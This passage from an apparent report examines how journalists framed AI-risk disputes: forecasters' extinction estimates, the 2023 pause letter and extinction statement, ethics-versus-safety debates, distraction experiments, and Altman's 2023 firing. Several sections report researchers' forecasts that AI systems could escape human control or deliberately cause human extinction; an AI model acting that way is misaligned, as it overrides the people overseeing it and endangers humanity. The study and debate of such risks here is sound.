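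If governments enforced an international halt to AI development for at least six months, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 9 percent, while the sceptics' would hardly change. The two-camp story is accurate about this difference. But the forecasts don't show that a pause itself would lower the risk, because a world that managed to agree on one might be safer for other reasons.

Participants' views on very fast economic growth did not follow the two camps. Ten said that catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. In the concerned group, six people took such growth as a good sign and five did not. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that something dangerous had arrived.

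### The longer run

The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics argued that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy such systems widely.

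A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was unsure whether "replacement" in this question includes people deferring to AI advisers that faithfully serve their interests. Amodei and his critics ran into the same ambiguity in November 2026.

Rosenberg and colleagues name four expectations that divide the groups: how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and how well society will respond. Timelines and alignment difficulty are familiar topics. Sceptics constantly mentioned the other two, which rarely come up in news stories. They said that killing the last people in remote places is hard and that governments would react after the first disasters. Survivors in remote places don't account for much of the gap, though. When asked for the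 probability that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity, the concerned group still said 32 percent and the sceptics 1 percent.

The groups also differed on misuse and misalignment. The concerned group's median estimate was a 12 percent chance that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.5 percent chance that people would use AI to cause it. The sceptics' estimates were 0.02 and 0.03 percent. For a milder outcome, a collapse in human well-being because people misuse AI, the sceptics' estimate was higher, at 4 percent against 2.

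The gap shrank when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being.

| Chance of at least one bad outcome (median) | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| at any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' first three figures add up to nearly 40 percent instead of 30 because the median for each period can come from a different person.

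How much agreement this represents depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. But widening the question increased the gap in percentage points, from about 20 to 27, and the gap fell to 10 only when the period was extended to 3023. Few people plan that far ahead, so an agreement that depends on the longer period has little bearing on what anyone should do now.

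### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everybody, after humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans will go on living safely beside something much smarter than they are. The sceptics cited the Y2K scare, and the concerned pointed out that the arrival of humans had been bad for large mammals on most continents.

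One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure". Suppose four things could each go wrong, independently, with a probability of 30 percent. A sceptic thinks extinction requires all four to go wrong, so the chance of extinction is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.8 percent. A concerned person thinks survival requires all four to go right, so the chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 percent, and the chance of extinction is 76 percent. Their estimates of extinction differ almost a hundredfold, even though they agree on the probability of each failure.

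The groups also gave different weight to theory. Blake told an opponent that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". The concerned group was more willing to trust a multi-step argument about an unprecedented event. No forecasting question about AI in 2030 will settle who is right about that, and the researchers admit they don't know where the difference comes from.

### What a reporter could take from this

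A story about speed against caution would have missed most of this and misplaced the sceptics, several of whom considered themselves worried about AI. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". A reporter who used the low number to cast this person as an opponent of regulation would have reversed their position.

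The project suggests that reporters are unlikely to fix their stories by finding the real crux. Twenty-two well-informed people looked for it for eight weeks, with moderators and 250 ideas, and their best candidate would remove a twentieth of the disagreement. An article that reduced the dispute to a single question would be wrong too. Reporters could instead ask each source what would change their mind. The answers would differ within the camps as well as between them.

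### Limits, and a question already settled

The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how many experts are on either side or in the middle. The institute's 2026 panel, which used a different definition of catastrophe, gave median estimates between those of the two groups. Even in the eight-week study, the lowest final estimate in the concerned group, 2.4 percent, was close to the highest in the sceptical group, 2 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that they measured many sets of views rather than two.

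The forecasts were also fragile. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group gave a median 37 percent chance of catastrophe if AI first caused two escalating disasters. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17 percent, so disasters that had raised the group's estimate of the risk now lowered it. Individual answers ran from 6 to 90 percent. Evidence that people can forecast well comes mostly from questions about the next two years, and nobody has shown that this skill carries over to 2100.

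CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to single probabilities altogether. Imagine a die with a star on one side and three more sides that might have one. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and giving a single number would hide how little you know. Some of the gap between 0.12 percent and 20 percent may come from people handling that uncertainty differently.

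The project also took place a few weeks after GPT-4 was released, and both kinds of participant have since had reason to think AI is moving quickly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

At least one of the 2030 questions now has an answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so the proof worked out with Claude settles the question. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers makes the formal decision, but little is left to decide. The concerned group had given this a 10 percent chance and the sceptics 20 percent, so on this question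 the less worried group had expected more of AI.

The answer does little to settle the larger dispute. The median sceptic had said it would make no difference, and the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20 percent if AI solved such a problem and about 24 percent if it didn't. The METR question would narrow the gap more, but mainly if the answer is no, which nobody can be sure of until the end of 2030.

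## The two open letters of 2023

While those forecasters argued on a private forum in the spring of 2023, a similar dispute was going on in public. In March the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for a six-month pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in California, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Reporters covered both as part of the contest between speed and caution. They also drew a second pair of camps from the arguments that followed, with people who worry about the harm AI does now on one side and people who worry about a future catastrophe on the other.

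### The pause letter in the news

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), fills less than two pages. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute said this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key company, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of very large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

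The Future of Life Institute argued for a pause by asking whether we should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away every job, become minds that might replace us, and take civilization out of our control. Propaganda is mostly misuse, lost jobs are neither misuse nor misalignment, and the last two dangers are close to misalignment. The institute proposed the same remedy for all of them.

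The first reports focused mostly on the proposed pause and its famous supporters. The Associated Press story, which ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt* (2023), opened with the question of whether tech companies were "moving too fast". Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) opened with a call to "slow down production". Fortune (2023) put Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak in its first sentence. The New York Times named Musk and quoted the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" in a sentence that George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2023) passed on to other journalists. Someone who read only these openings would learn who wanted to slow down but little about why. The Associated Press came closest to giving a reason when it mentioned technology that "could one day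 outsmart humans".

Wired covered the dangers better, mentioning lost jobs and misinformation in its second paragraph. But its headline, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, was wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause would not have affected systems already on the market.

Musk was the obvious name to lead with, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that his foundation was a major donor to the institute. The institute's staff, not Musk, wrote the letter, with advice from Stuart Russell and from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. Most other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

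### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories what they had meant by signing. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories.

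Almost none of these signatories had really hoped for a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. One had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

People signed the letter calling for a moratorium to get the attention of different audiences. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators. James Koppel, whose greatest fear was extinction, would have done a lot to persuade one more person to take the risk seriously. Joe Kwon, who studies how models behave in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with public attention even if the moratorium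 failed.

Their worries were just as varied. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, complained that no civil engineer would build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it out. Vardi worried about phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman, in South Africa, worried about criminals who clone a voice and pretend to have kidnapped its owner. Winfield was angry that technology companies hire content moderators cheaply in poor countries and leave them without psychological support. Most of the interviewees mentioned jobs.

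They did agree that AI development was moving too fast, and none of them wanted to leave it entirely to the free market. The label "caution" was therefore accurate, but it didn't show how far each of them would go. Koppel thought a 1 percent chance of extinction was reason enough not to build anything stronger than GPT-4. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who had signed the same letter, wanted OpenAI only to let outsiders examine its data and training methods, not to stop what it was doing. Barto wanted strict rules for industry but none that would hold back research.

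The students wrote this paper for a university course, without peer review, and admitted to an "exceptionally small sample size". Nearly three quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute. They report "most", "many" and "several" instead of numbers, and their wording is inconsistent. In the full paper, most interviewees mentioned job losses, but in their summary for Communications of the ACM, the students described the experts as "universally concerned". They held the interviews mostly in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, when signatories may have wanted some distance from the letter.

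The institute counted 27,565 signatures by May 5, and Struckman and Kupiec put the number above 50,000, so 37 people are too few to show what share of the signatories feared extinction. But a few cases like Vardi's show that a signature was poor evidence of what a person believed. The institute acknowledged in its answers to questions that not all its signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent".

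### Critics with little in common

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In TIME on March 29, he wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none. But more than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and GPT-4, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long, or about sixty times the length of the pause. He also argued that people would have to succeed at the first attempt, since nobody would be left to learn from a failure. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and a limit on computing power that governments would lower over time.

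Some readers accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of proposing nuclear strikes. He replied in a later note that he had written that countries should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" when enforcing a ban on large AI training runs, because the target might retaliate. He was right about what he wrote, but a policy that risks nuclear war is extreme either way.

Four researchers whose work the institute had cited objected for very different reasons. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered on March 31 that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted people from what companies were already doing. They listed exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought describing software as a mind shifts the blame from the companies that build it to the machine. Instead of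 a pause, they wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

Gebru and her colleagues said that the letter addressed none of these harms, which is too harsh. The institute had asked about propaganda and recommended the watermarks that the critics themselves praised. Some signatories, such as Winfield, had signed partly out of concern about exploited workers and concentrated power. But the four critics challenged the speed-against-caution story more directly than anyone else in the dispute when they wrote that the AI race was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

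Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to the letter citing her research. Reuters reported her complaint in an article that contrasted apocalyptic scenarios with "risks now", but she fits neither side. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which she wrote with Benjamin Bucknall, argues that the AI people already use could make other existential threats worse, for example by influencing decisions about nuclear war or climate change. She told Reuters that AI would not need human-level intelligence to do that.

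Tegmark replied that a citation meant only that the cited researchers endorsed that sentence. This is a weak defence, because the sentence was about AI "with human-competitive intelligence", and both Dori-Hacohen and Gebru's group had written about dangers from systems without it.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the premise that such systems were close. In April he and the AI researcher Andrew Ng explained why in an online discussion, VentureBeat reported. LeCun expected machines to match people in every field within a few decades, but said that nobody yet had a design that could do it, and that trying to make it safe now was like designing seatbelts before there were cars. He also thought that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be clever enough to give it good objectives. Ng added that if AGI was 50 years away, a six-month pause would achieve very little,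 and that a law to enforce one would be terrible innovation policy. Neither opposed all regulation, and LeCun wanted governments to regulate products but not research.

| | How soon is powerful AI? | Main worry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | sooner than many expected | propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | a six-month pause and shared safety rules |
| Yudkowsky | a lab could reach it without noticing | the death of everyone | an indefinite worldwide ban |
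| Gebru and colleagues | the question is a distraction | exploitation, synthetic media, concentrated power | disclosure and liability |
| LeCun | some time in the next few decades | unsafe products, a few companies with too much power | rules for products, freedom for research |

Yudkowsky and LeCun are the furthest apart, and they disagree most about whether people will be able to learn from mistakes. LeCun compared AI to cars, which were dangerous at first and became safer as people found out what went wrong and added brakes, belts and traffic lights. Yudkowsky thought the first serious failure of a superhuman AI would leave people no chance to learn from it. A six-month pause makes little sense on either view, since it would be unnecessary if LeCun is right and too short if Yudkowsky is. It makes most sense to someone in between, who thinks a few months of rule-making could prevent a bad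 mistake.

Rapid progress since 2023 has weakened the part of LeCun's argument that depended on human-level AI being far off, but it is still unclear whether the failures will start small.

### A sentence that almost anyone could sign

The May 30 statement was much shorter, at 22 words. In it, the Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not explain when or how AI might cause extinction, and it proposed no policy.

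The two texts therefore gathered different kinds of people. Supporting a pause requires one particular answer to the question about slowing down, which rules out half of the sixteen positions, at least on paper. The extinction statement rules out almost none of them. Someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could sign it, as could someone who fears a machine that escapes control. Altman and Amodei signed while their companies were training stronger models, and Bengio, who had asked for a pause, signed too. Journalists could truthfully describe all of them as worried about extinction, but this could mislead readers into expecting them to act as one movement.

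Vague wording is useful because it shows how many people share a concern before they argue about remedies. Employees of the leading AI companies took a similar approach in July 2026, when they called for the means to slow AI development. thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees wrote about "pacing" development rather than pausing it, asked only for preparations, and did not spell out every danger, so that people with different views of the risk could sign. According to Fortune (2026), the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown, because none of them could credibly slow down alone.

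The names of company heads on the extinction statement also fed a suspicion that the warning was self-serving, because an AI that might end the world must be very powerful, and companies benefit when investors and recruits believe that. The suspicion may be justified, but the warning could be true even if companies profit from it.

### Four debaters and one motion

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against. Mitchell is a computer scientist who studies how AI falls short of human understanding, and is not the Margaret Mitchell who worked with Gebru.

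Bengio and Tegmark made roughly the same case, but their opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, made different ones. LeCun described AI as a technology with enormous benefits, whose problems engineers would solve as they had solved others. Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence in the near term, and thought the important risks were immediate ones such as lost jobs and disinformation. Someone who agreed with LeCun would feel cheerful about AI and someone who agreed with Mitchell might well feel worried, but both would vote against the motion.

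The debate format put LeCun and Mitchell on the same side. A motion needs two teams, so everyone who rejects it is grouped together, whatever their reasons. If the motion had been that AI research should go ahead without delay, LeCun would surely have supported it, since he had taken that position in April, but it is much less clear that Mitchell would have joined him.

News reports can have the same effect without a motion. In July, Fortune (2023) wrote that AI had "divided experts" and counted two of the three "godfathers of A.I." among those who saw it as a possible cause of humanity's downfall. The article was about experts who played down that risk, but they also wanted a code of conduct, international collaboration and strong regulation. A reader who assumed they wanted to speed up AI development would have been wrong.

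### Present harms against future catastrophe

By the summer, many people saw the argument as one between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Reporters, who needed a critic of the pause letter, had helped. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters both that the Future of Life Institute had cited her work and ignored real victims, and that the term "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear, but the first criticism made a better story. Some of the participants drew the same line. That summer Nature published an editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. In March the institute had also called the two kinds of risk "not mutually exclusive challenges".

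Two scholarly papers call the divide a false binary, though they are not independent, since Luke Thorburn of King's College London worked on both. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a stereotype of each group and then disputes it. In these stereotypes, "Ethics" people care about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, think the problems are social, and consider the excitement about AI unjustified, while "Alignment" people care about extinction, think the problem is technical, and take the excitement seriously.

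According to the paper, both groups want responsible development, and both blame competition between companies, weak accountability and the difficulty of controlling AI systems. They also agree that technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously and that the work needs people from many disciplines.

Alignment researchers and ethics researchers differ mainly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Alignment researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future. This leads to disagreements about urgency, money and regulation, and also to mistrust, because people who are sure that a danger is imaginary may start to wonder why others keep talking about it.

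The paper also describes grievances that did not come from news coverage. Some ethics researchers lost their jobs for raising concerns about AI, at companies that now spend heavily on alignment. Some alignment researchers say that colleagues mocked them and that this hurt their careers. The two groups also have different manners. When alignment researchers went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI, their hosts felt interrogated. Some terms also cause offence. "Near-term" suggests that people who study discrimination are short-sighted, and "safety", when it refers only to extinction, suggests that discrimination is not a safety problem for the people it hurts.

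In *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recommend that institutions give different teams responsibility for different concerns, that researchers test disputed claims by experiment where they can, and that people say publicly when they agree with the other side. They call such people "surprising validators", and worry that these validators disappear once people sort themselves into two groups. They think the lesson also applies to the dispute between accelerationists and people who favor caution.

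"False binary" is a slightly misleading name for what these papers describe. If the groups differ mainly on whether AI could escape control, they disagree about timelines and how hard alignment is, and these are real disagreements with large consequences. The 2023 paper acknowledges that views on several such questions may line up with the divide. Its stronger point is that many people, such as Dori-Hacohen, hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The ethics-against-safety story wrongly presents a disagreement about facts as one about whose victims matter.

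The story of present against future harms also leaves out the people who want to go faster. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), compared three texts, one from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one by Andreessen, and one from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded. MIRI and DAIR both oppose building certain systems. MIRI wants an international halt because a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, while DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse systems that harm them, even when the technology works. Andreessen thinks that almost everything good comes from growth, and treats both kinds of refusal as obstacles. Because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the three groups themselves and used one text for each, their paper cannot show that there are exactly three. But the comparison does show that a story of speed against caution,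 which has room for Andreessen, would put MIRI and DAIR in the same camp despite their different reasons for refusal.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Gebru and her colleagues, the *Nature* editorial and many others claimed that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. According to the university's announcement, AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about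 AI's benefits. The researchers then compared how worried people were about each kind of risk.

Headlines warning of extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about present harms such as bias and lost jobs held steady. If the warnings distracted people, that concern should have fallen. Overall, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, which makes the result more convincing because their concern had plenty of room to fall.

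This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever frightens them most. It tells us less about the version that most troubled critics in 2023. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, ethics researchers feared that extinction talk would distract regulators, academics and funders. Those groups' worries may not compete, but they have limited time and money. Suppose a headline raises a reader's fear of extinction from 4 to 5 out of 10. Her fear of biased software can stay at 7. But if a parliamentary committee has time for only four hearings, each one on extinction leaves one fewer for other topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, finding that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas,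 funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms harder to see.

To test that, someone would have to track grants, hearings and regulators' staffing over several years and compare work on present harms before and after the spring of 2023. Alarm about extinction could take money from research on bias, but it could also persuade politicians to care about AI at all and so bring in money for both kinds of research. Alignment researchers dispute that the imbalance exists.

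The experiments also have more ordinary limits. Reading some headlines in an online survey is a weak imitation of years of news, and worry measured soon afterwards may not last. Gilardi sensibly concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", but the experiments did not compare kinds of debate. Participants saw headlines about catastrophe or about present harms, but none of the three sets presented these as rival concerns, with an ethicist calling extinction a fantasy and a safety researcher calling bias a detail. Readers of that kind of story, which the pause letter produced, might worry less about both concerns or trust neither speaker.

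## The firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

On Friday, November 17, 2023, less than six months after Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction, OpenAI's board dismissed him as chief executive. OpenAI was a business controlled by a nonprofit, and the directors' job was to make sure that AGI benefited all of humanity. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said had hindered the directors in their work. The announcement included no examples.

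Four of the six directors had voted to remove him:

- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of the Georgetown research centre CSET

They also took the chairmanship from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned that night. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman and Brockman jobs. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman came back. Sutskever signed it too. On Tuesday night OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley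 and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

### An explanation within a day

Reporters had to explain the firing with almost no information from the people who had done it. On Saturday, Axios admitted in *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) that it did not know the full story, but traced the conflict to "disagreements over Altman's work to speedily popularize and commercialize generative AI". The Washington Post announced a "growing rift in AI industry" in its headline that day.

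The New York Times, in an article that India's Deccan Herald republished, wrote of a "conflict between fast growth and AI safety". Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking told its reporters that he thought Altman paid too little attention to the technology's dangers. Two of them added that he resented his shrinking role in the company. The same article also included the best early evidence against the safety explanation, a message the reporters had seen that assured employees the firing was not because of misconduct or the company's finances, safety or security.

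By Monday The Economist had published *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*. The article called the reasons for the firing unclear, but presented the firing as the most dramatic sign yet of a divide between "doomers" and "boomers", its word for accelerationists. It also described Altman as sympathetic to both groups, which makes his dismissal an odd illustration of the split. It noted that the supposed doomers tended to be companies with a lead to protect, and the boomers companies trying to catch up.

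Shear contradicted the safety explanation almost at once. He had asked the directors for their reasons before taking the job, and he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) that they did not remove Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have accepted without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. His account may be incomplete, since he had customers and staff to calm and the word "specific" leaves room for a general disagreement. But he had publicly favoured slowing AI down, so he had little reason to hide a safety motive he would have shared. Fortune (2023) reported that when Altman returned, Shear said he was "deeply pleased".

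Other outlets kept to the first explanation. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* repeated a claim by an unnamed Bloomberg source that Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialization, safety and speed. At the end of the month, CJR, a magazine that reviews the press, concluded that "those in favor of accelerating AI research appear to have won the day".

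### Later evidence from interested people

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for OpenAI's new board. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the decision to fire Altman came from a breakdown of trust, not from "concerns regarding product safety or security, the pace of development" or the company's finances. The lawyers thought the board had acted within its powers, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

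OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, since customers would hesitate to buy products that its directors thought unsafe. A committee of the new board released the summary when it recommended that Altman stay, and the company did not publish the full report. The conclusion is also narrower than it looks, because the lawyers ruled out concerns about what OpenAI had told investors, customers and business partners, but not about what Altman had told the board, which was the directors' original complaint.

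In May 2024, Toner accused Altman of withholding information for years and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that he had lied to other directors to push her off the board. Altman replied that he disagreed "very significantly" with her recollection.

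Toner had lost her board seat and had an unpopular decision to defend. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a blog post that examines her claims one by one, found them hard to check. The model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for eight months, and Altman said the company had expected only a low-key research release. Toner had offered no details or documents about the safety processes, which matter most here.

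In October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath for *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

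Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her stories with the other people involved. One story was about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through an internal safety board. Sutskever had accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on this. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the board had reviewed the model or whether Altman had opposed a review, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

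Sutskever's testimony makes it hard to treat the directors as one safety camp. He had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish a paper that praised Anthropic while she sat on OpenAI's board, and at one point he had supported asking her to leave. A day or two after the firing, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic and letting its leaders run OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the others were much more supportive, and Toner seemed the keenest. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner answered that this would be consistent with its mission, but Sutskever thought it definitely would not be.

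ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to go easy on Altman. But he had also founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, and had to explain why he helped fire Altman and then signed the letter to bring him back.

Sutskever's answers also allowed a small check on a book about OpenAI that Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote from insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from the book as a story of conflicts, accusations and shifting alliances. Hagey had a book to sell and relied on sources who had their own versions to promote. Sutskever confirmed her report that he had waited for the right moment, but denied that he had expected employees to cheer.

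The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The table gives the testimony of four other witnesses, as reported by Ortutay and O'Brien in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026), Khaleej Times in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) and ABC7 News.

| Witness | Testimony | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | "no one single cause", but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight | defending her vote |
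| Murati | Altman told different people opposite things, but she wanted him to stay | co-founded her own AI company |
| Shivon Zilis, a former director | the board had "extreme concern" that nobody told it about ChatGPT's release | works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |
| Altman | there were "misunderstandings", and he did not try to deceive the board | his job and reputation |

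Musk, whose own AI company competes with OpenAI, presented himself in court as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Testimony that the directors had fired Altman for moving too fast would have helped Musk. Toner and Murati talked mainly about Altman's honesty, which also helped Musk because his lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers played recorded testimony from McCauley, who had voted for the firing, to show that the company's leaders thought massive outside investment was necessary.

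An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the case did not resolve why the directors fired Altman.

### What remains of the safety explanation

Three of the four directors who fired Altman worried about advanced AI. The New York Times described Toner and McCauley as having ties to effective altruism, and Sutskever as increasingly sharing the movement's fears. Nobody in these accounts attributes a strong view on AI risk to the fourth, D'Angelo, but he voted for the firing, and Sutskever thought D'Angelo was most likely the one who had asked for the memo.

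A dispute over safety also helped bring on the crisis. In *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she co-wrote, Toner criticized the rush that followed ChatGPT and, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot. Altman complained about the paper in an email to colleagues. The directors then compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented one of them in order to get rid of Toner. Toner said they were already seriously discussing firing him at the time. The paper was about safety, but the directors objected to what they saw as Altman's lie.

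Honesty and safety are hard to separate in a company with such a board. An executive who lies to the board about whether a new model has passed its safety review deceives the directors who want faster progress as much as those who want a slowdown. But a director who thinks a future model could kill everyone has more reason to treat the lie as grounds for dismissal, because she depends on the executive's word for what she most needs to know. Sutskever seems to have reasoned this way. In court he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported, and in 2023 he had told staff that the firing was necessary to protect the mission.

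On this account, the directors' dispute was about whether a board can supervise a chief executive it doesn't believe, which is not one of the four questions that divide experts. Fear of AI made the dispute more serious, but the directors did not vote on how fast to develop AI.

Both sides arguably had a reason to play down safety after the firing. OpenAI wanted to reassure customers, and the former directors looked better dismissing a liar than dismissing a man for succeeding too quickly. This weakens the law firm's summary and Toner's interviews as evidence that the firing was not about safety. It weakens Sutskever's memo less, because he wrote it for the independent directors before the firing and sent it by disappearing email for fear of leaks. He may still have stressed dishonesty because it was the charge most likely to persuade all three of them. The merger talks suggest that safety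 did matter to the board, since directors who cared only about candour would have had no particular reason to consider handing OpenAI to a company whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety.

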